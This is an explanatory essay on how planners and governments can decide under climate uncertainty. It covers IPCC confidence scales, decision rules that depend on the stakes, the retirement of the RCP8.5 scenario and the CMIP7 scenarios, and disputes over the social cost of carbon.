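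A coastal planner who reads only the main range may mistake 1.01 metres for the maximum possible rise. Sea level could rise further even if the ice sheets behave as expected, because "likely" leaves up to a third of the probability outside the range. But relying only on the 2-metre figure may lead the planner to spend heavily on a wall that the town never needs. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* reports that the sixth report presented its projections in a way meant to keep both kinds of uncertainty in view when regional bodies adapt them for local use.

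How much each figure matters depends on the decision. The central estimates of sea level rise by 2050 range only from 0.18 metres under very low emissions to 0.23 metres under very high emissions, so the town can replace a promenade with a 25-year life without worrying much about ice cliffs. Ice cliffs matter more for a sea wall meant to last until 2100. The town could build the wall for a 1-metre rise and pay more now for foundations that would bear a higher wall later.

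Lipscomb and his co-authors (2025) are wary of acting on early results. They think an influential study that projected rapid sea-level rise from the retreat of Antarctic ice did not justify near-term action. Planners who act too soon on such a study may build the wrong thing and have to reverse course. Lipscomb and his co-authors would have a diverse group of experts judge the strength of the evidence, and would call a claim actionable only once it passes a threshold of confidence. This is reasonable for a wall that the town can raise later. It works less well for the site of a power station, which nobody can move if the early result turns out to be right.

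### Higher stakes, wider ranges

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill propose that the confidence a decision requires should depend on the stakes. They start from the problem that the IPCC's findings don't fit existing decision rules. Minimising expected cost requires a single probability for each outcome, but the IPCC gives ranges with a confidence level attached. A rule that compares options by their worst expected cost can use the ranges but ignores the confidence levels. Other rules use confidence, but they require a number for how much more confidence one claim deserves than another, and the IPCC only ranks its levels.

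Brian Hill had published a rule in 2013 that needs only the ranking. It works in three steps.

1. Experts arrange sets of probability distributions one inside another. The smallest set contains their best estimates, and each larger set adds distributions that they find less plausible. The larger the set, the more confident they are that it contains the right distribution.
2. The decision-maker works out how much is at stake and how cautious to be, and from this decides how much confidence to require.
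3. The decision-maker takes the smallest set that meets this requirement and applies a rule for sets of probabilities, such as choosing the option with the lowest worst expected cost.

For rain tomorrow, the smallest set might give a chance of 40–60%, the next 30–70% and a third 10–90%.

The Fifth Assessment Report states with medium confidence that the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C is at most 10%. It also states with high confidence that the chance of a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C is at least 66%, which leaves at most about a third for all other values. The findings therefore support two upper limits on the chance of a value above 6°C, one of 10% with medium confidence and one of about a third with high confidence.

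Suppose scientists have medium confidence that the chance of the sea flooding a certain street in the next 50 years is at most 10%, and high confidence that it is at most 33%. The town owns a car park and a hospital on the street, and for each, protection would cost a fifth of the damage it would prevent.

| | Cost of protection | Damage if flooded | Worst expected damage, medium confidence | Worst expected damage, high confidence |
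|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | £20,000 | £100,000 | £10,000 | £33,000 |
| Hospital | £20 million | £100 million | £10 million | £33 million |

The town decides that medium confidence is enough for the car park. At that level, the worst expected damage is £10,000, less than the £20,000 cost of protection, so the town does not protect the car park. For the hospital, it requires high confidence. The worst expected damage is then £33 million, more than the £20 million cost of protection, so the town protects the hospital.

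A town that minimised expected cost with a single probability would treat the two buildings alike, protecting both if the probability was above 20% and neither if it was below. A town that always used the same set of probabilities would also treat them alike, because the hospital's figures are the car park's multiplied by a thousand. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill similarly compare a nuclear plant near a town with a bus ride without a ticket, and think it reasonable to be more cautious about the plant even if the costs and benefits differ only in scale.

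A Bayesian could reach the same decisions by treating large losses as disproportionately bad, as with the sea wall. The two explanations can lead to different decisions when the odds are well known. If long flood records put the chance firmly at 8%, both sets shrink to that one number. The hospital's expected damage is then £8 million, and under Hill's rule the town leaves it unprotected, though the Bayesian might still protect it. A town that could not afford to rebuild its hospital should therefore include that hardship in its estimate of the damage, whichever rule it uses.

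Hill's rule also implies that the low-confidence ice-sheet projections belong in the larger set, which the town uses when most is at stake. The low confidence applies to the projections themselves, and a range wide enough to allow for them deserves more confidence than one that leaves them out.

The scheme is attractive partly because scientists supply only the sets, while the public or its representatives judge the stakes and decide how cautious to be. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill recommend that IPCC authors report an outcome's chance at more than one level of confidence where the evidence allows. They also want policymakers to tell authors at the start which levels they need. An author who reports only one level may appear to have chosen it on the reader's behalf.

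### What the probabilities would mean

Harris argues that the IPCC could not apply the scheme coherently, because Bradley, Helgeson and Hill do not explain what kind of probability the sets contain. They could contain estimates of real chances, like the odds on a roulette wheel. Confidence would then be the IPCC authors' degree of belief that the real chances lie in a given set. Harris accepts that this is coherent, but it does not fit climate sensitivity, where the published distributions mostly reflect incomplete knowledge.

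The sets might instead contain degrees of belief that take account of all the evidence. Harris sees two obstacles. Hardly any such distributions exist, even for sensitivity, which scientists have studied far more thoroughly than, for example, monsoon rainfall. Harris also knows of no principled way to sort them by plausibility. Sorting them by the amount of evidence wouldn't work, because they all use the same evidence.

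The authors could also collect the distributions from published studies and sort those, which Harris suspects is what Bradley, Helgeson and Hill had in mind. But a study of ancient climates, for example, gives a distribution based only on that evidence. In Harris's view, such a distribution is one input to an overall estimate, not an estimate that anyone holds, so a range taken across several of them has no clear meaning as a probability.

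Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that Harris misunderstands the proposal in two ways. First, they defend trading precision for confidence. Given fixed evidence, an author can make a narrow claim with less confidence or a wide claim with more. They blame opposition to this on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the IPCC. Second, they say they never committed to a particular procedure for making confidence judgements. They add that the sixth report did use a version of the procedure that Harris criticises.

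Bradley and colleagues have the better case on the trade-off. The fifth report's statements about sensitivity already imply two ceilings on the probability of values above 6°C, so the panel's readers face the trade-off whether or not its authors spell it out. The second reply is less helpful, because authors would still need a way to decide which distributions go into which set. Bradley and colleagues acknowledged in the 2017 paper that the IPCC would need a common standard, so that "high confidence" meant the same to every team of authors and to policymakers.

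### How IPCC authors read the scales

The panel's authors disagree about what the existing terms mean. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who were contributing to the sixth report and its special reports. In 2018, 346 of them opened the survey, but many skipped questions, so most results rest on far fewer answers. Only 16 physical scientists answered the question about following the guidance, and 81% of them said they did so always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists.

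Kause and colleagues then gave the experts phrases such as "likely, with high confidence" and asked what range of probabilities each one meant. They counted an answer as correct if it fell within the official range, so 70–80% was correct for "likely" but 60–80% was not.

| Phrase | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
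| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Officially, "likely" means 66–100% at either confidence level. But when confidence was only medium, the experts gave wider ranges and moved them towards 50%. They seem to have treated weaker evidence as a reason to change the probability itself. *Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) reports interviews with IPCC authors that fit this interpretation. Some authors regarded the two scales as interchangeable, while others took confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate.

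A planner who reads the phrases as these experts did could count the same doubt twice under Hill's rule, first by widening the probability range because confidence is only medium, and then by moving to a larger set for the same reason. If the IPCC printed the percentages beside the words, as Kause and colleagues suggest, the planner would at least start from the range the IPCC intended.

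## Emission scenarios without probabilities, and the retirement of RCP8.5

Each of the IPCC's ranges for future sea level applies only to a particular emission scenario. The IPCC does not assign probabilities to these scenarios, and their designers have declined to do so for a quarter of a century. Many users nonetheless treated the most extreme scenario, RCP8.5, as the expected future without climate policy. In April 2026, the designers of the next set of scenarios called emissions that high implausible.

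### From a story about society to a flooded street

A scenario starts as a story, such as one of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) that researchers published in 2017. In SSP3, nationalism revives, countries raise trade barriers and climate policy collapses. In SSP5, economies grow and technology advances quickly, and people burn fossil fuels freely. A chain of models then turns the story into information a planner can use.

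| Step | What comes out | Uncertainty that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Story about society | Population, income, policy | What people and governments will choose |
| Energy and land-use model | Emissions, use of land | Cost of technologies, supply of fuels, form of the model |
| Carbon cycle | Carbon dioxide in the air | How much land and ocean will absorb as they warm |
| Climate model | Temperature, rainfall | Climate sensitivity, missing processes, natural variability |
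| Impact model | Floods, harvests, damage | Local detail, and how well people adapt |

New and Hulme's *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios* describes a cascade of uncertainties. A researcher who uses a single scenario follows one path through the cascade and has no probability for its outcome.

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, report that energy modellers got similar emissions from SSP3, a story of a divided world, and SSP5, a story of a prosperous one. The climate would be much the same in both, but the damage would differ because people in the SSP3 world would find it harder to adapt. The scenario designers therefore regard the stories as illustrative and expect other researchers to combine the same climate runs with different stories.

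Two conventions have hidden part of the uncertainty. In earlier rounds, climate modellers all started from the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so the spread of their results left out uncertainty about the carbon cycle. In the new round, modellers whose models can calculate concentrations from emissions will start from emissions instead. Energy modellers still leave out the economic harm from climate change, because impact researchers would otherwise count it twice. The high-emission scenario therefore describes a world that warms by more than 3°C without any loss of harvests or income, and Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that they consider it plausible only on that assumption.

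The chain is also slow. In the previous round, five years passed between the energy-model runs and the last climate runs, so by 2020 the first five years of the projected period were already over. Impact studies came even later.

### Why the designers gave no probabilities

In 2000, a team led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic wrote a special report on emissions for the IPCC, using six models to produce 40 scenarios. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) recounts the report's position that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios and that the full range was the best description of the uncertainty.

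The climatologist Stephen Schneider disagreed in 2001. The IPCC (2007) summarised the argument on his side. If experts do not supply probabilities, decision-makers will supply their own, without the techniques that help experts to control well-known biases. The formula for the probability of a flood shows why this is hard to avoid:

P(flood) = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × P(flood, given that scenario).

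Climate and impact modellers can estimate the second factor. A council that compares the cost of a wall with the damage it expects has also assumed values for the first, the probability of each scenario, even if it never wrote them down. If it averages over the 40 scenarios, it gives each a probability of 1/40, and its answer depends on how many variants of each story the team happened to write.

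Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess the most likely one. Lempert and colleagues later defended this position more fully. They accept probabilities for physical quantities such as climate sensitivity, which the temperature record helps to estimate. They are much more doubtful about probabilities for population, technology and politics, which affect one another and may change as much in this century as they did in the last. They also repeat the worry that each side in a dispute will pick the probabilities that suit it.

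Another difficulty is that emissions, unlike climate sensitivity, depend partly on what the readers of the scenarios decide. If experts give a low-emission future a probability of 10%, they are partly forecasting what governments will do after hearing their advice.

Schneider was right about what users would do, but experts would not necessarily have given good probabilities. RCP8.5 appeared in 2011, after a decade in which global emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%. A panel of experts polled that year could easily have overestimated the scenario's probability.

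Some researchers still want probabilities for emission scenarios. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* proposes relative likelihoods for the standard scenarios, on the grounds that planners with limited money need a full estimate of risk. Van Vuuren and colleagues think probabilistic studies of emissions can be valuable, but they left probabilities out of the new set of scenarios because such studies require judgements that are not widely shared.

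### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In 2007, climate modellers needed new inputs, but energy modellers had no time to build new stories first. Gavin Schmidt (2026) explains in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that the modellers therefore chose four Representative Concentration Pathways, including RCP8.5, that spanned the published scenarios. This let the climate models start running while the stories were left for later. The numbers in the pathways' names, from 2.6 to 8.5, give the radiative forcing in 2100, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre.

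RCP8.5, the highest of the four pathways, represented a world without climate policy. *Factcheck*, an article by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief, places it at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature. In its fifth report, the IPCC projected about 4.3°C of warming under this pathway by the last two decades of the century.

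Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" treated one possible world without climate policy as the most likely one. Other no-policy scenarios had emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, but climate modellers had only four pathways to run, and RCP8.5 was the one that represented no policy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame the confusion on poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. In 2021, Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, said the label was still entirely accurate, in a statement quoted by Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*.

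Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had already argued in 2017 that RCP8.5 was never realistic. It required the world to increase its coal use about fivefold by 2100, partly by turning coal into motor fuel once oil ran short, and they doubted that so much recoverable coal existed. In 2022, Pielke, Matthew Burgess and Ritchie examined more than 1,000 scenarios in an IPCC database and found that the plausible ones centred on a forcing of about 3.4 in 2100, with an upper end near 6.

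In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They argued that it became less plausible each year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but over the past decade they have stayed closer to RCP4.5.

The two criticisms lead to different estimates of how much progress the world has made. Hausfather and colleagues compare current policies, which they put at 2.8°C of warming in 2100, with the average no-policy scenario in the IPCC's latest database, which reaches about 3.5°C. By that comparison, policy and technology have lowered projected warming by about 0.7°C. The gap between current policies and RCP8.5 is about 1.7°C, so using RCP8.5 as the baseline more than doubles the estimated progress. Hausfather and colleagues admit that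 nobody can know what path the world would otherwise have taken. Even so, their comparison is fairer to the critics than the common claim that climate policy saved the world from RCP8.5.

### What the high scenario was good for

Climate modellers have their own reasons for wanting an extreme scenario. The effects of a large change in greenhouse gases are easier to measure because natural variability obscures those of a small one. Schmidt adds that the IPCC's sixth report described the world at 2, 3 and 4°C of warming by averaging results from the time each model reached that level. Only SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had enough models reaching 3 and 4°C. This use of the scenario does not depend on whether anyone will ever burn as much coal as it assumes.

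RCP8.5 can also be used to explore the impacts of lower emissions, which could be similar if warming soils and forests release more carbon than expected or the climate proves more sensitive. For example, the central estimate of warming by 2100 in the new High scenario is 3.3°C, but one run in twenty exceeds 4.4°C, close to the central estimate of 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5.

Schmidt's example from ice sheets is less convincing. None of the ice-sheet models driven with RCP8.5 showed Greenland melting as fast as it really is. He infers that where models respond too weakly, an exaggerated forcing might give a more likely result. It might, but the modeller would be using a false input to correct a structural error, with no way to tell whether the two errors cancel in 2100. It would be safer to say that the ice models respond too weakly and to widen the range of projections.

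None of these uses supports a claim about what will happen in 2100 without climate policy. Modellers should also have less need for a stand-in now that they can start from emissions, because their results will then include uncertainty about the carbon cycle.

### The scenarios of 2026

The new set of scenarios belongs to the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which coordinates the world's climate modelling groups. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the old high emissions "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. They propose seven scenarios, from Very Low to High. In the High scenario, countries roll back their climate policies, while in Medium they keep the policies in force in 2025 but add none.

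*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), published by Carbon Brief after the final emissions became public, runs the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The new scenarios span 1.6 to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the old ones. The Medium scenario reaches 2.9°C. The table gives the two ends of the range, with carbon dioxide emissions in billions of tonnes.

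| Scenario | Set | Emissions, 2024–2100 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | Old | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 | Old | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High | New | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Very Low | New | 310 | 1.6°C |
| SSP1-1.9 | Old | 110 | 1.5°C |

The bottom of the range moved up because the rapid fall in emissions that starts in 2020 in the lowest old scenarios did not happen. No scenario now keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout. In the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C around mid-century and then falls, which requires removing 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150. The Low-to-Negative scenario requires removing 2,360 billion tonnes, about 60 years of today's emissions. Critics have given far less attention to whether removal on that scale is plausible than to the coal use in RCP8.5.

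The designers still give no probabilities and warn that even Medium is not the most likely future. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. This is a crude probability judgement that sorts scenarios into plausible and implausible, and the designers concede that it is subjective. They also predict that experts will find High and Very Low less likely than the scenarios in between, since they deliberately pushed both to the limit of what they considered plausible.

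Some critics think the High scenario goes beyond what is plausible. *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, published by the American think tank AEI, quotes the climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque, who found the upward bend of emissions in the draft version hard to justify. Pielke objects to the large population the scenario assumes and notes that the April version had a forcing of 6.7, above the ceiling of about 6 that his own study found. That version was a placeholder. According to figures in his later post, *The Retreat Continues* (2026), the final version has about a fifth less carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the placeholder, so the objection is now weaker.

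Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* reports that warming under the High scenario could still easily exceed 4°C if the climate or the carbon cycle responds more strongly than expected. It projects that High will reach the old scenario's 2100 temperature by about 2150.

### Late admission or routine update

Pielke called the change the most significant development in climate research in decades. In his view, the responsible committee has finally admitted that its leading scenarios describe impossible futures. He thinks this leaves tens of thousands of papers, and the policies and regulations that relied on them, with an unsound basis. He rejects the explanation that cheap renewables and climate policy made the scenarios implausible, because he thinks they were implausible from the start.

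Schmidt considers the change of scenarios routine. Each round of CMIP needs new ones because they have to continue from a historical record that has grown since the last round. The switch from history to scenarios came at 2000 in the third round, 2005 in the fifth, 2014 in the sixth and 2023 in the seventh. Everyone involved had expected a new set for years, and he thinks talk of an official retraction is in bad faith.

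Both leave something out. Scenarios are routinely replaced, but lowering the top of the range this much is new. Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each of the last four generations through one model. The first three reached between 4.6 and 4.9°C in 2100, and the latest reached 3.3°C. The change came late, nine years after Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's paper on coal, and Schmidt himself complains that updates take about a decade when they could be annual.

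But an implausible scenario can still be possible, and Pielke's criticism is too broad. Using RCP8.5 to reach 3°C of warming doesn't weaken a paper on how crops respond to that warming, but a paper that reported the losses under RCP8.5 as the cost of doing nothing needs redoing. Pielke seems to accept this distinction, since he agreed in a comment under Schmidt's post that extreme scenarios have many legitimate scientific uses.

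Politicians had already taken up the criticism. In 2023, the Heritage Foundation published Project 2025, a policy plan for a second Trump term, which proposed that the US Environmental Protection Agency stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those based on RCP8.5. An executive order of May 2025 cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. On 16 May 2026, President Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted that its projections were wrong.

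McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC had not admitted anything. It neither designs nor owns the scenarios, and it replied that the new paper was part of the wider research literature. The executive order is harder to dismiss, because its warning against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome repeats one that Hausfather and Peters gave in 2020. But the order does not support the further step of ignoring high warming altogether. Hausfather and colleagues remark that an administration that rolls back climate policy and keeps coal plants open is moving the world towards the High scenario.

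### Plans that used RCP8.5

Schmidt thinks the more serious misuse happened outside climate science. Banks and consultants have treated the projections as predictions, and adaptation planners have often assumed that one pathway was the most likely. How much the retirement of RCP8.5 matters to them depends on what they used it for and how far ahead they looked.

In 2020, the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, began a trial stress test in which insurers estimated their weather losses up to 2050 under RCP8.5. A supervisor deliberately chooses a harsh case to find out which firms would be in trouble, so the test is useful even if the case is unlikely. The choice of scenario also matters less over a period this short. In the new set, warming passes 2°C in the 2040s under High and only a few years later, around 2050, under Medium. An insurer that had entered the same losses in its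 accounts as the expected outcome, or had extended them to 2100, would have to redo the work.

The most detailed simulations in the UK's UKCP18 projections, on a 2.2 km grid fine enough to represent individual storms, followed only RCP8.5. A drainage engineer in London who wanted that detail therefore had to use that scenario. She can still use the runs by looking up the heaviest downpours when the simulated world has warmed by 3°C, whatever the simulated date, and then estimating when the real world might reach that temperature. Hausfather estimates that this would happen in the 2080s under the High scenario and about 2110 under Medium. A sewer that she expects to replace in 2070 may not need to cope with those storms, but one that has to last until 2120 probably does.

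This method works for rainfall because storms respond to warming quickly, but it works badly for sea level, which depends on how long the warmth has lasted as well as how great it is. A town that designed its wall for a rise of 1.01 metres, the top of the IPCC's likely range under very high emissions, cannot simply assign that rise to a later date. It can expect somewhat less ice melt and seawater expansion by 2100 than it planned for. But the largest figures for sea level came from doubts about the stability of ice sheets, which evidence about emissions, such as the price of solar panels, does not resolve. The town would therefore be unwise to save money on the foundations because of the change in scenarios.

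### Using a set of scenarios without weights

A planner cannot calculate an expected cost from seven scenarios that have no probabilities. She also cannot treat the middle scenario as a best guess, or treat the share of scenarios in which a plan fails as the plan's probability of failure. The designers acknowledge that the future might fall outside the range, so she cannot treat the top of the range as a limit either.

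A planner can start with the plan. Lempert and colleagues contrast two uses of the same sample of many thousands of model runs. The first is to report how the results are distributed, which requires a weight for every input. The second is to sort the runs by whether the plan works, then describe what the failures have in common so that the planner can look for a cheap way to guard against them. They do not claim that the second use is more objective, because someone still has to choose which models and futures to include.

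Probabilities conditional on a scenario can sometimes settle a decision by themselves. Hausfather puts the chance that warming exceeds 4°C by 2150 at about 25% under Medium and 60% under High. Suppose a port can strengthen its defences for £10 million, which pays off only if warming exceeds 4°C by then. Setting aside the long delay, suppose for now that the port considers only these two scenarios.

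| Loss avoided above 4°C | Chance needed to justify the cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £15 million | 67% | Do not strengthen, even under High |
| £30 million | 33% | Depends on the weight given to High |
| £50 million | 20% | Strengthen, even under Medium |

In the first and last rows, nobody has to say how likely High is. In the middle row, if w is the weight on High and the rest goes to Medium, the work is worthwhile when

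0.25 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w > 1/3,

which means when w is above about 24%. The port's managers can then argue about whether a worldwide rollback of climate policy is more or less likely than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact probability.

These answers hold only for the scenarios considered. If the port adds the Low scenario, in which warming in 2100 is about 1.8°C and the chance of passing 4°C is close to zero, the answer in the last row depends on how probable the manager thinks each scenario is. If she gives Low a probability above 20% and Medium the rest, she would now leave the defences as they are.

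## The social cost of carbon

The port in the last example could sometimes decide without agreeing on a probability. A government that regulates cars, power stations and gas wells has too many decisions to study each one that way, so it may ask economists for a single price to use in all of them. This price, the social cost of carbon, is the money value of the harm that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does over all the years it affects the climate. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at about $190.

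An agency multiplies the social cost of carbon by the tonnes of carbon dioxide that a proposed rule would avoid and counts the result as a benefit. A rule that costs $150 per tonne avoided and has no other effects passes a cost-benefit test at $190 per tonne but fails at $51, the official value two years earlier.

### From a tonne to a price

Economists calculate the social cost of carbon with an integrated assessment model, which combines simple models of the climate and the economy. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for this work, built one of the first, DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy), in the early 1990s. *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) describes the parts that such models share, which in simplified form make a chain.

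1. **Output.** The model projects how much the world will produce each year.
2. **Emissions.** It multiplies output by the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output. Climate policy can lower this second figure, at a cost that the model also estimates.
3. **Warming.** Emissions build up in the air. If the concentration settles at G parts per million, the eventual warming is the climate sensitivity multiplied by ln(G/280)/ln 2. With a sensitivity of 3°C, a concentration of 700 leads to about 4°C.
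4. **Damage.** A damage function converts warming into a share of output lost.
5. **Discounting.** The model converts future losses into today's money.

To find the social cost of carbon, the economist runs the model twice, adding one tonne of emissions in the second run, and compares the damage year by year:

social cost = sum over all later years t of (extra damage in year t) / (1 + r)^t.

The discount rate r usually comes from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, r = δ + ηg. Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The term δ is the rate at which the model discounts people's welfare merely because they live later.

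Nordhaus chose δ = 1.5% and η = 2 to match market data. The British economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for a δ close to zero, with η = 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Nordhaus's discount rate is 5.5% and Stern's is 2%. At those rates, $100 of damage a century from now counts as 47 cents today for Nordhaus and $13.80 for Stern. Pindyck reports that Nordhaus's analysis implied a social cost of about $20 or less and Stern's more than $200, though they also differed about damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

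This dispute is partly about how much people alive today owe future generations, so better climate data would not settle it. Pindyck considers δ a policy choice on which economists have no special authority.

### Two damage functions

The 2008 version of DICE used a damage function equivalent to

D = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²),

where T is warming in degrees Celsius and D is the share of output lost. The economist Martin Weitzman thought its losses far too small at high temperatures. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, kept the formula but added a second term, (T/6.081)^6.754, to the denominator. He chose the two numbers so that the loss would be 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C.

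| Warming | Loss in DICE | Loss with Weitzman's term |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

At 2°C the functions differ by about 0.05 per cent of output, which is far too little to detect among everything else that affects an economy. Economists therefore cannot use data from mild warming to choose between the functions, however many years of data they have. A good fit to past data hides this kind of structural error.

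Weitzman treated his own damage function as a guess. He wrote that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations, and invited readers to substitute their own. He wanted to show how much the results depend on that guess. If greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of losing more than half of consumption is about 0.1% under the DICE function and 19% under his, with the same probabilities for warming in both cases. Nordhaus had not projected damage beyond 6°C, and Weitzman thought that was wise.

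The choice of damage function also matters at lower temperatures. *Few and not so far between*, a statistical analysis of published damage estimates, found that earlier analyses had made the damage curve too flat, partly by counting duplicate estimates. Replacing only the damage function in the 2013 version of DICE with the paper's own raised the social cost of carbon three- to fourfold.

### Weitzman's fat tails

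Weitzman also worried about the probability of extreme warming. He compared three distributions for climate sensitivity, each with a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

| Distribution | Chance above 6°C | Chance above 10°C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (thin tail) | 1.9% | 0.00007% |
| Lognormal (intermediate) | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Pareto (fat tail) | 6.4% | 1.4% |

In a fat-tailed distribution, probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The three distributions are similar for moderate warming, but the fat-tailed one assigns warming above 10°C a probability about 20,000 times as high as the thin-tailed one does.

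*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that limited evidence alone produces fat tails. Suppose outcomes follow a normal curve, but researchers have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. To account for this uncertainty, they must average over every width that the data allow, including some very large ones. The average has a fat tail even though each curve in it has a thin one. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains fatter than a normal curve's for any finite number of observations.

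The tail matters because a given loss reduces welfare more when people are poorer. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^a, so that a smaller a means a fatter tail. In the standard economic formula with η above 1, the loss of welfare at low consumption grows in proportion to 1/c^(η − 1). Each time c halves, the chance falls by a factor of 2^a and the loss rises by a factor of 2^(η − 1), so the total expected loss is finite only if η is less than a + 1. With a = 3, for example, each halving adds a quarter as much to the expected loss as the one before if η = 2, but twice as much if η = 5, in which case the total grows without limit.

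Weitzman's own model has an even fatter tail, and the value today of one extra unit of future consumption has no upper limit in it if people are at all averse to risk. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He set a floor on consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. Under one assumption about that payment, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If the payment is ten times larger, the floor is 0.1%. The calculation then gives a finite answer, but the answer depends heavily on a floor nobody knows how to set. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

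### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of a strike, which no society would do. Another is that possible warming has no upper limit. Nordhaus used Antarctic ice cores to estimate a ceiling on climate sensitivity of roughly 12°C.

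He also pointed out that the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their expected harm would not affect what anyone should do, even if it were infinite.

Nordhaus used economic disasters as evidence on the tail, collecting ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused most of the worst falls. He took the exponent a to be about 3 and concluded that the theorem would apply only if risk aversion, η, were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

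This part of the reply is weaker than it looks. The halving argument gives a threshold of 4 for the expected loss, but Weitzman's theorem concerns the value of an extra unit of consumption. That value grows as 1/c^η, so its threshold is a itself, or 3, which is the value of η in Weitzman's 2012 base case. Nordhaus's own estimate of a was only 2.36 for falls in output of more than 70%. National disasters are also an uncertain guide to a global one, since a country at war can still trade with countries at peace.

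Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, and the climate evidence has since moved in his favour. Weitzman's fat-tailed distribution gives an 11% chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C, whereas the IPCC's sixth report gives a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, which leaves at most a 10% chance of any value outside it. But there is reason to distrust a single price even without the infinity. The two damage functions give finite losses of 8% and 50% at 6°C, and a modest chance of reaching that temperature is enough to make the price depend on which function the economist picked.

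### Whether an invented number is better than none

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued that policymakers can learn "very little" from these models. He objects to their false precision as much as their error. A modeller can choose the discount rate and the damage function freely enough to get almost any result, yet the output looks like a scientific measurement.

Some of the apparent evidence is circular. Nordhaus supported his damage function by citing an IPCC statement that 4°C of warming could cost 1 to 5% of world output. Pindyck traced that range to the IPCC's own survey of integrated assessment models.

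Pindyck also doubts the form of the equations. DICE subtracts climate damage as a share of each year's output but doesn't change the growth rate. If warming slows growth instead, as some studies of past temperatures suggest, the losses compound. Cutting growth from 2% to 1.9% a year leaves output about 9% lower after a century. Running the model with random parameters cannot correct a wrong equation, as he notes in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018).

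The usual defence is that every climate policy implies a price anyway, just as the town's choice of sea wall implied probabilities. A regulator who rejects a rule that costs $60 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided and has no other benefits has treated the harm from a tonne as less than $60. Critics can inspect that price more easily if it comes from a published model than if it comes from a minister's hunch. An American appeals court took a similar view. It sent back a rule because the government had put no money value on the carbon dioxide the rule would avoid, and federal agencies began to use the social cost of carbon regularly in 2008, after that decision (EPA, 2023).

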